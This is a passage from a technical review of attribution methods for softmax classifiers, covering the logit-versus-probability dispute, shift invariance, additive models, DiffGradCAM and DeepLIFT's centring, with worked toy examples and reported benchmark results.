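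Cai and colleagues trace part of this result to features with negative scores, which survive because the test removes the highest-scoring features first. Suppose many cats and a few dogs in a set of photographs have pointed ears. The ears score high for "cat" and negatively for "dog", so the test erases them from the cats but leaves them on the dogs. In the altered photographs, only dogs have pointed ears, so a retrained model can use them to recognise dogs. Cai and colleagues prove, with an approximation, that a shared feature becomes more informative about the class in this way, assuming the feature is more common than the class.

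Their alternative is to keep the highest-scored features and remove the rest, so that high accuracy after retraining counts in a method's favour. They compared the two tests on three image collections, removing 90% of the features each time. They applied both tests to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy after retraining over five runs.

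| Images | Features kept | Random scores | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest-scored 10% | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Highest-scored 10% | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Lowest-scored 10% | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR10 | Highest-scored 10% | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10 | Lowest-scored 10% | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
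| STL10 | Highest-scored 10% | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

ROAR keeps the lowest-scored features, so low accuracy indicates a good method. By this measure, all three methods appear worse than random scores. All three outperform random scores when the highest-scored features are kept instead, and Integrated Gradients performs best on every dataset.

Cai and colleagues also suggest checking whether the features a method scores highest are more useful than those it scores lowest. If they are not, the method may be assigning signs wrongly. Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass on MNIST but fail on CIFAR10 and STL10, where their lowest-scored features gave slightly higher accuracy than their highest-scored ones. This is to be expected, because a gradient measures how the output would respond to a brighter pixel, not what the actual pixel contributed.

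The experiment shows that features with low scores can carry a lot of information, but it does not show how much of this effect is due to the softmax. A feature that lowers the class's logit also remains after the removal, and the experiment did not compare explanations of logits with explanations of probabilities. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) raise another problem with both tests in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. The pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class, so a retrained model may learn from the shape of the mask.

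Retraining a large network many times takes a lot of computation, so for ImageNet, Cai and colleagues adjusted only the final layer, using 10% of the training images. They also tried removing the features with the largest absolute scores, which leaves no strong negative scores behind. With half of the features removed, ResNet50 reached 50.1% accuracy when they kept the features that Integrated Gradients scored highest, compared with 38.1% for random scores. Accuracy fell to 20.9% when they removed the features with the largest absolute scores.

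On SwinT, which has a different architecture, keeping the half of the features that Integrated Gradients scored highest gave 52.0% accuracy, barely above the 45.4% for random scores. Removing the highest-scored features left accuracy at 48.0%, higher than removing features at random. Adding noise along the path from the baseline to the image raised accuracy for the highest-scored half to 68.5%. Cai and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may have done poorly because the effects of interacting features cancel along a straight path, or because the output barely changes over most of the path (saturation).

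### The dispute over logits and probabilities

Saturation is also the main argument for explaining logits. When a class's probability is close to 1, it has little room to rise, and its slope is close to zero for every feature. In the toy model with only wheels present, the probability of "truck" is 0.965. Its slope with respect to wheels is 0.136, although adding the wheels raised the probability by 0.631. The logit's slope is 4 throughout. Sarpong and Commey give a more extreme example, where the output rises by 0.993 from the baseline to the input but its slope at the input is only 0.034.

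Log-probabilities only partly solve the problem. Their slope is the bracket in the softmax formula without the factor $p_k$, so they stay sensitive when a class's probability is small. But as $p_k$ approaches 1, the mean weight approaches the class's own weight, so the bracket shrinks to zero. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), which scores pieces of evidence in models that combine several kinds of data, uses the predicted class's logit.

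The argument for explaining probabilities is that they are more relevant to the decision. Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can behave identically around an input and still have very different logit slopes. They also consider cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When there is a single correct class, this loss is the negative logarithm of that class's probability. The slope of that probability is enough to calculate a feature's effect on the loss, whereas with logits one would need the slopes for all the classes.

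Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods that use the gradient at a single point, such as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap by weighting a network's internal feature maps by the gradient of the class's output. Methods that follow a path from a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, are less affected by saturation because they add up the entire change. In the example with wheels, such a method gives the full 0.631. Lerma and Lucas suggest log-probabilities as a third option, although in preliminary tests these mostly gave heatmaps very similar to those for probabilities.

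Huaiguang Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows both problems with Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the boxer, while the one for the probability does not. For an axolotl that the network recognises with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the probability heatmap misses the animal and the logit heatmap finds it. Let $E_k$ be the logit heatmap for class $k$. The probability heatmap for class $c$ is then

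$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k (E_c - E_k)$$

This is the softmax slope formula in another form. Subtracting the heatmap for "boxer" removes the dog from the explanation of "tiger cat". When $p_c$ is almost 1, every other $p_k$ is almost 0, so the whole heatmap fades.

Huaiguang Cai keeps the heatmap from fading by explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability, but the sign of the sum can be misleading. For the photograph with sharp focus and fur, the slope with respect to ears is +1 for the "dog" logit and −0.46 for the log-probability. Their sum is +0.54, although adding the ears makes "dog" less likely.

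One remedy for methods that only query the model is to explain the log-odds of the predicted class against the rest. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a case where two redundant cues support a prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Explaining the log-odds requires no extra model queries. According to the paper, it will probably work less well on less confident predictions, because inputs with most features hidden can have probabilities near zero, where log-odds become extreme.

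### Evidence from language models and benchmarks

The same arguments arise for language models, which act as classifiers when they choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary. Researchers study their components by activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probabilities can overlook components that work against an answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that an answer with an average logit and one with a much lower logit can both have a probability near zero, so a component that pushes an answer down may have no visible effect on its probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that probabilities can also exaggerate effects, using a case where a modest change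 in the difference between two logits becomes a jump in probability.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) measures probabilities because a token's logit can move in the opposite direction to its probability. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits but reports that stopping at the logits misses some components that suppress an answer, although others recommend logits for finding such components.

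In tests on image classifiers, whether it works better to explain logits or probabilities depends on the attribution method. Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a certain trigger pattern, so they knew which pixels had caused the prediction. They then replaced the highest-scored pixels with those from the clean image and checked whether the prediction changed back. Grad-CAM-type methods did better when they explained probabilities, while path methods such as Integrated Gradients did better with logits. Results for methods based on plain gradients varied, although using logits helped them locate the trigger. The differences were smaller on datasets with more classes.

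By contrast, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its own path method gave worse results when explaining logits instead of probabilities. This held in all nine combinations of dataset and network, on a measure based on inserting and deleting pixels. The paper attributes small or unstable gradients to saturated logits, whereas most of the other work locates saturation in the softmax. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also favours the softmax output, arguing that explanations computed from it are more closely connected to the prediction.

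A test scored on probabilities might favour explanations of probabilities. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found a consistent pattern within each dataset whether they measured changes in logits or in probabilities. But their trigger is an unusual feature, because the network learned to associate it with a single class. The sign is most likely to differ between logits and probabilities when a feature supports two competing classes, as pointed ears do, and the trigger test does not cover such features.

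*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measures how much the choice of output matters when everything else stays the same. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients on 120 questions to rank the tokens in each prompt by their attribution to one token of a language model's answer. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings) was 0.57 between logits and log-probabilities, 0.62 between logits and probabilities, and 0.47 between log-probabilities and probabilities. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, because the attributions for this model fell well short of adding up to the change in output.

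Attributions for probabilities and log-probabilities can correlate weakly, even though one output always rises when the other does, because an attribution that averages several changes can have opposite signs for the two. For example, a photograph might contain only wheels and pointed ears, and the baseline neither. Adding the ears first lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.333 to 0.245, while adding them after the wheels raises it from 0.018 to 0.042. The fall is larger in absolute terms, so the ears' Shapley value for the probability is −0.032. The rise is larger in relative terms, so their Shapley value for the log-probability is +0.279. Their Shapley value for the logit is +1.

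## Why one class's score cannot be read on its own

A softmax classifier's probabilities determine the differences between its logits, but not the logits themselves. Two models can therefore give the same probabilities for every input, even though a feature raises a class's logit in one model and lowers it in the other.

### Shift invariance

Suppose one adds the same amount $g(x)$ to every class's logit for an input $x$. The new softmax probabilities are

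$$\frac{e^{z_k + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_k}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Adding the same amount $g(x)$ to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. This property is called shift invariance. $g$ can be any function of the input, because the probabilities are calculated for one input at a time.

In the toy model, let $g(x)$ be −2 for photographs with pointed ears and 0 for all others. Adding it to every logit has the same effect as replacing the ear weights of 2, 1 and 0 with 0, −1 and −2. A photograph with sharp focus, fur and pointed ears then has the following scores:

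| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight of pointed ears | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New weight of pointed ears | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Original logit | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| New logit | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Probability with either set of weights | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |

With the all-absent baseline, the ears' attribution to the "dog" logit changes from +1 to −1. Someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell which set of weights the model uses, however many photographs they try.

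The same happens with Shapley values for any model. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(z_k + g) = \phi_i(z_k) + \phi_i(g)$$

so each feature's attributions to all the classes move by the same amount. A suitable $g$ can give the attributions for one class any values at all. For example, setting $g = -z_{\text{dog}}$ makes the "dog" logit zero for every input, and every feature's attribution to it is then zero too. Rodríguez's regression does this with school, its reference outcome.

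The differences between logits do not change, because $z_j - z_k = \ln(p_j/p_k)$. Under both sets of weights, pointed ears favour "cat" over "dog" by one point and "dog" over "truck" by one point. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) applies this to language models whose providers release only log-probabilities. Outsiders can recover each logit minus the mean of all the logits, but not the logits themselves. A two-class model with a single logit avoids the problem because that logit is already a difference between two scores.

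### Identical predictions with different heatmaps

Shift invariance also affects gradients. Adding $g$ to every logit adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit's gradient but doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that one can give logit gradients an arbitrary structure without changing how a network classifies its inputs. They call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own" and note that much heatmap research relies on them.

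In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the effect on Grad-CAM heatmaps for VGG19. They added the same term to every logit, and made that term depend on activity in the top left corner of the last feature maps. In their examples, which included photographs of a soccer ball and a dog, the altered network's logit heatmaps highlighted the top left corner whatever the image showed. The network's probabilities did not change, and heatmaps computed from them still highlighted the relevant part of the image.

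The demonstration needs only a few images because the algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same for all of them. The examples do not show how often such a term arises by accident. Lerma and Lucas prove that further training would not remove the term, because the loss does not depend on it. They say ordinary training could conceivably produce the same problem, but they give no example.

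Explaining probabilities avoids this problem, but gradients can mislead for other reasons. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient.

### Additive models with several classes

Shift invariance also causes trouble for models designed to be easy to read. In a generalised additive model, the logit of class $k$ is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

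$$z_k(x) = \sum_i f_{ik}(x_i)$$

The curve $f_{ik}$ gives the contribution of feature $i$ to class $k$ for each value of the feature. With two classes, each feature has only one curve, and its rises, falls and jumps match those of the predicted probability. For example, a physician can see from the age curve in a model of pneumonia deaths that there is a small jump in risk at 67, soon after the usual retirement age.

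Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, show that this reading fails with more than two classes. They built six models with a single feature and three classes, A, B and C:

- All three curves rise.
- All three curves fall.
- The curves for A and B rise, and the curve for C falls.
- Two curves fall at first, and then all three rise.
- The curves drop sharply in the middle.
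- The curves oscillate.

All six models make identical predictions. As the feature increases, A becomes more likely and both B and C become less likely. Someone looking at the third model would wrongly conclude that B becomes more likely.

The six models belong to what Zhang and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of models with the same predictions. Adding a function $g_i(x_i)$ to all the curves for one or more features $i$ turns one member of the set into another.

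All the members rank the classes in the same order. Suppose one feature changes, turning the input $x$ into $x'$, and the logit of class $k$ changes by $\delta_k$. The softmax formula then gives

$$\frac{p_k(x')}{p_k(x)} = \frac{e^{\delta_k}}{\sum_j p_j(x)\, e^{\delta_j}}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so ranking the classes by $\delta_k$ also ranks them by the ratio of new to old probability. In the toy model, adding pointed ears to a photograph with sharp focus and fur multiplies the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "truck" by 1.49, 0.55 and 0.20. Both sets of weights give this order, but you can't tell from either set which classes gain probability.

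#### Choosing one set of curves

Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms for choosing one member of the equivalence class. The axiom of monotonicity requires each curve to follow the average trend in its class's log-probability. For every class $k$, feature $i$ and feature value $v$,

$$\nabla f_{ik}(v) \times \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_{x_i} \ln p_k(x) \mid x_i = v\bigr] \geq 0$$

Here $\nabla$ is the slope or, where the curve jumps or the feature is discrete, the size of the next step. The average is over all data points where feature $i$ has value $v$. The product is negative if the curve rises while the log-probability falls on average, or the reverse, so the axiom rules out both cases.

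The smoothness axiom requires the curves to vary as little as possible, measured by the total of their squared slopes and squared jumps. This removes unnecessary jumps, so readers can focus on those that reflect sudden changes in the predictions.

Their method, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), takes a trained model and finds the equivalent model that satisfies both axioms. For each feature, it works as follows:

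1. At each value of the feature, calculate the average slope of every class's log-probability. This determines which curves may rise and which may fall.
2. Subtract from every curve's slope the mean slope over all classes, which makes the sum of the squared slopes as small as possible.
3. If a curve now has the wrong direction, change the subtracted amount just enough to correct it.
4. Add up the changes in slope along the range of the feature to obtain $g_i$, and add this function to all the feature's curves.

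The third step always has a solution because, by the ranking result, the slopes put the classes in the same order as the average changes in log-probability. A single cut-off therefore separates the classes that gain from those that lose.

Suppose the weight of pointed ears for "dog" were 1.2 instead of 1, and every photograph without pointed ears showed sharp focus and fur. Subtracting the mean weight of 1.07 would give "dog" a weight of +0.13, although adding the ears makes "dog" less likely. The method therefore subtracts 1.2, which gives weights of 0.8, 0 and −1.2. The weight for "dog" is now zero instead of positive, but the ears still lower the probability of "dog".

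#### Causes of infant death

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to records of all live births in the United States in 2011, about 4 million. The 12 classes are "alive", the ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. More than 99% of the infants survived.

Software usually plots such a model relative to a base class, here "alive", and sets that class's curves to zero. The curves for all 11 groups of deaths then fall as birthweight rises from 0 to 3,000 grams and as the Apgar score, a rating of the newborn's health from 0 to 10, rises from 0 to 9. Low birthweight and a poor Apgar score therefore seem to raise the risk of almost every cause of death. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

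The curves look alike because each shows the probability of a cause of death relative to the probability of survival. If the smallest infants' probability of survival fell from 0.99 to 0.10 and their risk of a fatal accident halved, the ratio of accidental death to survival would still increase about fivefold, so the curve for accidents would rise.

After post-processing, the curves for birthweight differ by cause of death. Deaths from complications of preterm birth, respiratory distress and several other causes become more likely at low birthweights. The risk of sudden unexpected infant death rises only slightly, and the risk of death by accident is lower for the smallest infants. The risk of death from congenital malformations peaks at about 1.5 kilograms. The risk from respiratory distress, circulatory problems and neonatal haemorrhage peaks at an Apgar score of about 3 or 4.

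Medical experts confirmed the birthweight patterns, which also agreed with existing knowledge. This supports the new curves, but the model often predicts the wrong outcome. In a test that kept only 1% of the surviving infants, it correctly identified an average of 23.6% of the cases in each of the 12 classes. Boosted trees, which can also use interactions between features, reached 24.6%.

#### Averages and single cases

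Even after post-processing, a curve may not match what happens for a particular input, because the monotonicity axiom applies to an average. Suppose half of the photographs without pointed ears show sharp focus and fur, and the other half show only wheels. Adding the ears changes the log-probability of "dog" by −0.60 in the first group and +0.87 in the second, for an average of +0.13. The axiom therefore rules out a falling curve for "dog", although the ears make "dog" less likely in half of the photographs.

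Zhang and colleagues introduce the axiom as a condition on the average probability, but their formula uses log-probabilities. As with Shapley values, the two averages can have opposite signs. In this example, the average probability of "dog" falls.

The raw scores of an additive model need the same caution. *EBM Internals*, from the documentation for the InterpretML software library, which fits such models, gives an example with three classes. For the lowest range of one numerical feature, the model adds 13.3, 14.0 and 5.7 to the three logits, and a comment in the sample code describes such scores as the feature's local importance. All three are positive, but the feature can't make every class more likely. Subtracting 10 from each would turn the last score into −4.3 without changing the predictions.

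### Whether training makes logits meaningful

The usual cross-entropy loss cannot give the signs a meaning, though something else about training might, since training produces one particular set of logits rather than an arbitrary one. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These slopes sum to zero over the classes, so adding the same small amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) adds that the loss has no curvature in this direction either.

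In a linear softmax model, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a feature's weights over the classes. If the weights for an "ear" feature add up to 3 before training, they still add up to 3 afterward, whatever the data. Part of each weight therefore reflects only the starting values.

In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in models of consumer choice. Their model combines readable coefficients, such as one for price, with a neural network that corrects the predictions. If the correction can reconstruct the price, it can cancel a change in the price coefficient, so training both parts together does not determine that coefficient. They avoid this by fitting the readable coefficients first and then keeping them fixed.

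#### Rules that fix the shift

Training often adds a penalty on large weights to the basic loss, and this penalty does depend on the shift. The squares of the original ear weights, 2, 1 and 0, add up to 5, and so do those of 0, −1 and −2. The smallest total that any shift can give is 2, for weights of 1, 0 and −1. A squared penalty would therefore lead to a third explanation, in which the ears count neither for nor against "dog".

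*Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) reports a similar result for a different penalty. Giving each feature's coefficients a mean of zero over the classes never increases the penalty, and the coefficients had zero means in every model fitted in the paper. The paper also explains that without such a rule, one could increase a feature's coefficients for all classes together and make it look more important than another feature.

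Developers of language models fix the shift because very large logits can make training unstable. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the developers of the language model PaLM proposed a penalty called z-loss. In its simplest form, it penalises the square of $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that adding $a$ to every logit adds $a$ to this logarithm, so the penalty depends on the common shift. The penalty is smallest when the exponentials sum to 1, in which case each logit equals the log-probability of its token.

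Another technique, μ-centring, subtracts the mean output weights after every training step, which keeps the mean logit at zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that z-loss does not do this, and that many different sets of logits can minimise it.

The rules assign different signs to the same change. The table shows how much each logit changes when pointed ears are added to a photograph with sharp focus and fur. The last row assumes that the model meets the z-loss target exactly.

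| Rule for fixing the shift | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights of the toy model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Cat" as the reference class | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Logits with a mean of zero | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exponentials with a sum of 1 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −1.60 |

All four rows describe the same change in the probabilities. A training rule can give the sign of a logit attribution a definite meaning, but readers need to know the rule to interpret the sign. Under z-loss, for example, the sign usually matches that of the change in log-probability.

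#### Evidence from trained networks

In ordinary image networks, the shared part of the logits may be small. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared standard Grad-CAM heatmaps with heatmaps for the target logit minus the mean of the other logits, a difference that stays the same when all logits shift equally. The comparison used 5,000 images and four networks trained on ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between the two kinds of heatmap was below 0.001 for every network. A large shared term that varied across the image would have made the heatmaps differ more.

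This suggests that the arbitrary part of a logit is often harmless, at least in standard image networks with many classes. But users cannot check this from the predictions, and the network that Lerma and Lucas altered would fail the comparison even though it classifies images exactly as before.

Srinivas and Fleuret have a different explanation for why the logit gradients of trained networks look sensible. One can treat $e^{z_k(x)}$ as a measure of how common the input $x$ is among members of class $k$, up to a constant. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives the softmax probabilities. On this view, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows which changes would make an image more typical of dogs. Adding $g$ to every logit changes how common each image is supposed to be, but equally for all classes, so the classification stays the same.

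They suspected that the gradients look sensible when this implied distribution resembles real images. To test this, they trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one normally, one with an extra term to improve the implied distribution, one with a term to make it worse, and one with a penalty on large gradients, which also turned out to improve the distribution. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained.

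The two networks with improved distributions did best and the one with the worsened distribution did worst. The result was the same when Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in the standard network's inputs. This supports their explanation, but it also means a logit gradient may not show what a user wants to know. For example, fur makes an image more typical of dogs but does little to distinguish a dog from a cat. They recommend avoiding logit gradients when explaining a classification.

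Lerma and Lucas argue that if logits were a network's real output and probabilities only a convenient way to display them, training would need a loss that compares the logits with target logits. The function "softmax cross entropy with logits" takes logits as input, but it applies the softmax internally and compares the result with target probabilities.

### Contrasting logits

The simplest repair is to explain a difference between logits. Piland and colleagues do this in DiffGradCAM, which replaces the target logit in Grad-CAM with

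$$\Delta_c = z_c - \beta(\text{logits of the other classes})$$

They try three versions of $\beta$: the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, and the logarithm of the mean of their exponentials. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit raises both $z_c$ and $\beta$ by $g(x)$, so $z_c - \beta$ stays the same in all three versions.

Removing the shift still leaves a choice of what to compare the class with. Adding pointed ears to the photograph with sharp focus and fur leaves $\Delta_{\text{dog}}$ unchanged when $\beta$ is the mean, because the "dog" logit and the mean of the "cat" and "truck" logits both rise by 1. The change is −1 when $\beta$ is the largest rival, "cat", and −0.96 when $\beta$ is the logarithmic version. Both sets of ear weights give these results.

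The choice also affects heatmaps for real networks. On ImageNet, the version with the mean closely matched Grad-CAM, while the mean squared difference from Grad-CAM was between 0.031 and 0.094 for the version with the largest rival and between 0.006 and 0.085 for the logarithmic version. Piland and colleagues take a close match with Grad-CAM as a sign of quality for networks that no one has manipulated, but this assumes that the Grad-CAM heatmap is right.

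In the DiffGradCAM experiments, contrasting logits generally made heatmaps harder to manipulate, although the results varied by network and the version that used the mean offered no advantage over Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt. Like Grad-CAM, DiffGradCAM sets negative values in the final heatmap to zero, so it doesn't show which parts of an image count against a class.

### Separate sigmoid outputs

Another fix gives each class an output that does not depend on the others. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) adds a second set of outputs to a trained image network. Each new output applies the sigmoid function to its own logit and is trained on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows a dog. The original softmax outputs stay fixed and still make the prediction, while the new outputs provide the heatmap.

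Shifting every logit by the same amount changes sigmoid outputs. If the toy model applied the sigmoid to its logits of 5, 4 and 0, the outputs would be 0.993, 0.982 and 0.500. With the alternative ear weights, they would be 0.953, 0.881 and 0.119. Under the sigmoid, the two sets of weights are therefore no longer equivalent, and a positive weight always means that the feature raises the class's output.

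The sign has a definite meaning, but training still involves the other classes. Each training image belongs to exactly one class, so the "not dog" examples are images of the other classes. If most of the animals with pointed ears in the training images are cats, the "dog" output may learn a negative weight for pointed ears. The explanation also describes the new outputs, not the softmax outputs that made the prediction, and the two sets of outputs may use different evidence.

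Oh and Noh tested the method on photographs of birds and cars by masking each image with the heatmap and measuring how much the class's score fell. A smaller fall suggests that the heatmap has kept the important parts. The method reduced the average fall in 17 of 20 comparisons. For Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 network trained on cars, the average fall decreased from 56.1% to 10.0%. For CAM, an older method, on the same photographs and type of network, it increased from 31.4% to 43.6%.

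On ImageNet, the new outputs raised the rate at which the network both predicted the right class and located the object from 37.0% to 44.7% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but lowered it slightly on ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. These tests provide little evidence about negative signs, because the method sets negative weights to zero before it draws the heatmap. Keeping the negative weights usually made the method worse at locating objects. With CAM on ResNet-50, for example, the rate was 39.8% with negative weights and 49.4% without them. A heatmap can locate an object well without showing which evidence counts against its class.

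### Multi-label classifiers

In multi-label classification, separate outputs suit the task because an input can have several labels. A photograph of a cat beside a dog can be labeled both "cat" and "dog". The probabilities do not have to sum to 1, so a feature can make every label more likely. The sign of its attribution for one label does not depend on how much it raises the probabilities of the others.

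*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) presents FLEX, a method for explaining such classifiers using only the input features and the classifier's yes-or-no predictions. For each label, FLEX compares the average feature values of inputs with and without the label, then adjusts the differences for correlations between features to give each feature a signed weight. It keeps the features whose values differ significantly between the two groups and divides them into a positive and a negative list. A feature can appear in the positive lists of several labels. If those labels were the only classes in a softmax classifier, this could not mean that the feature raises all their probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to one.

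White tested FLEX on five datasets with six classifiers each. The area under the ROC curve measures how well scores separate positive from negative predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. FLEX's area was at least 0.90 in all 30 combinations and above 0.96 in 25. But FLEX was fitted to the same predictions it was scored on, which favours it. It also assigned some labels too often. On a dataset of protein functions, only 25% to 58% of the labels it predicted matched the classifier's.

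The signs describe FLEX's linear approximation, which may differ from the classifier. They can also be hard to interpret when features are correlated, because the significance test is applied to each feature alone, while a feature's weight also depends on the other features. A feature that is more common among inputs with a label can therefore still appear on that label's negative list.

Different classifiers can also assign similar labels for different reasons. On a dataset of emails, White compared the 20 most important features for one label in a logistic regression and in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to similar examples. The two lists had no features in common.

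## Features shared by all classes and the meaning of zero

In a softmax classifier, a feature that adds the same amount to every logit can't make any class more likely. Its attribution should therefore be zero for every class, but its raw logit attributions equal the amount it adds. In the toy model, sharp focus gets +1 for "cat", "dog" and "truck", which looks like evidence for all three. Subtracting a feature's mean contribution over the classes corrects this. Readers still have to interpret zeros with care, because a feature can get a zero for several other reasons.

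### The cancelling exponential

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) derives the rule from the softmax formula. If feature $i$ has the same weight $w$ for every class, the factor $e^{w x_i}$ appears in every exponential and cancels, so changing the feature's value does not change any probability. This is a case of shift invariance. For example, adding sharp focus to a photograph with fur and pointed ears multiplies all three exponentials by about 2.72 and leaves the probabilities at 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005.

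Shapley values for probabilities, log-probabilities and one-versus-rest log-odds follow the rule automatically, and only those for raw logits need a correction. Sharp focus doesn't change any of the first three outputs, so the dummy property gives it a Shapley value of zero.

For log-probabilities, the correction is the probability-weighted mean in the softmax slope formula. In Nguyen's language model experiment, the top five prompt tokens for logits and the top five for log-probabilities overlapped by only 60%. Apart from numerical error, the probability-weighted mean accounts for the whole difference.

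### DeepLIFT's adjustment

The 2016 paper introduced DeepLIFT ("Deep Learning Important FeaTures"), which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. For each connection, DeepLIFT computes a multiplier, which is the contribution passed along the connection divided by the sending neuron's difference from its baseline activation. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. To score a feature, DeepLIFT multiplies together the multipliers along each path from the feature to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's difference from its baseline value. The feature scores add up to the output's difference from its baseline value.

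Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits because redundant evidence weakens the scores for a saturated output. Suppose a sigmoid output has the logit $x_1 + x_2$ and a baseline of zero for both features. If $x_1$ is 100 and $x_2$ is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the whole increase of about 0.5 is attributed to $x_1$. If both are 100, each feature's attribution is only about 0.25, although $x_1$ adds 100 to the logit in both cases.

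Explaining logits avoids this problem but gives credit to shared features. The 2016 paper therefore subtracts the mean over all classes from each input's final-layer weights, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the same subtraction from the finished scores:

$$\tilde\phi_i^c = \phi_i^c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i^k$$

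The result is the feature's centred contribution to class $c$. When the logits come from a linear layer, as they usually do, both versions give the same scores. In the toy model, every feature happens to have a mean contribution of 1:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp focus, raw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharp focus, centred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur, raw | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Fur, centred | 1 | 1 | −2 |
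| Pointed ears, raw | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pointed ears, centred | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of centred contributions | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The softmax of the sums in the last row gives the same probabilities as the original logits of 5, 4 and 0. Each feature's centred contributions add up to zero over the classes, so a feature that counts for one class must count against at least one other.

Weighting the classes equally is a choice. Sharp focus would get zero under any weighted average, because it contributes the same amount to every class. The zero that pointed ears get for "dog" depends on both the weights and the list of classes. If the classes are weighted by their probabilities in the full photograph, the mean rises from 1 to 1.72 and the ears' score for "dog" becomes −0.72.

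The argument for the adjustment is algebraic, and neither paper tests the adjustment separately. The 2017 paper's test on handwritten digits ranks pixels by the difference between their scores for two classes, which cancels the mean. Its test on DNA sequences uses separate yes-or-no outputs, which don't need the correction. The 2016 paper uses photographs from 200 classes but compares the heatmaps only by eye.

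#### The same ambiguity among inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a similar adjustment for inputs that always sum to a constant. A network for DNA often has four inputs per position, one for each letter, and exactly one of them is 1. Subtracting the same amount from all four weights and adding it to the intercept leaves the output unchanged.

This can reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose every photograph is either indoors or outdoors, and the "dog" logit has weights of 3 for indoors and 1 for outdoors. Changing the weights to 1 and −1 and adding 2 to the intercept leaves the logit unchanged. But with a baseline of zero for both inputs, "outdoors" counts for "dog" under the original weights and against it under the new ones. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend giving such weights a mean of zero, so that a score measures the letter at a position against the average letter.

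### Different reasons for a zero

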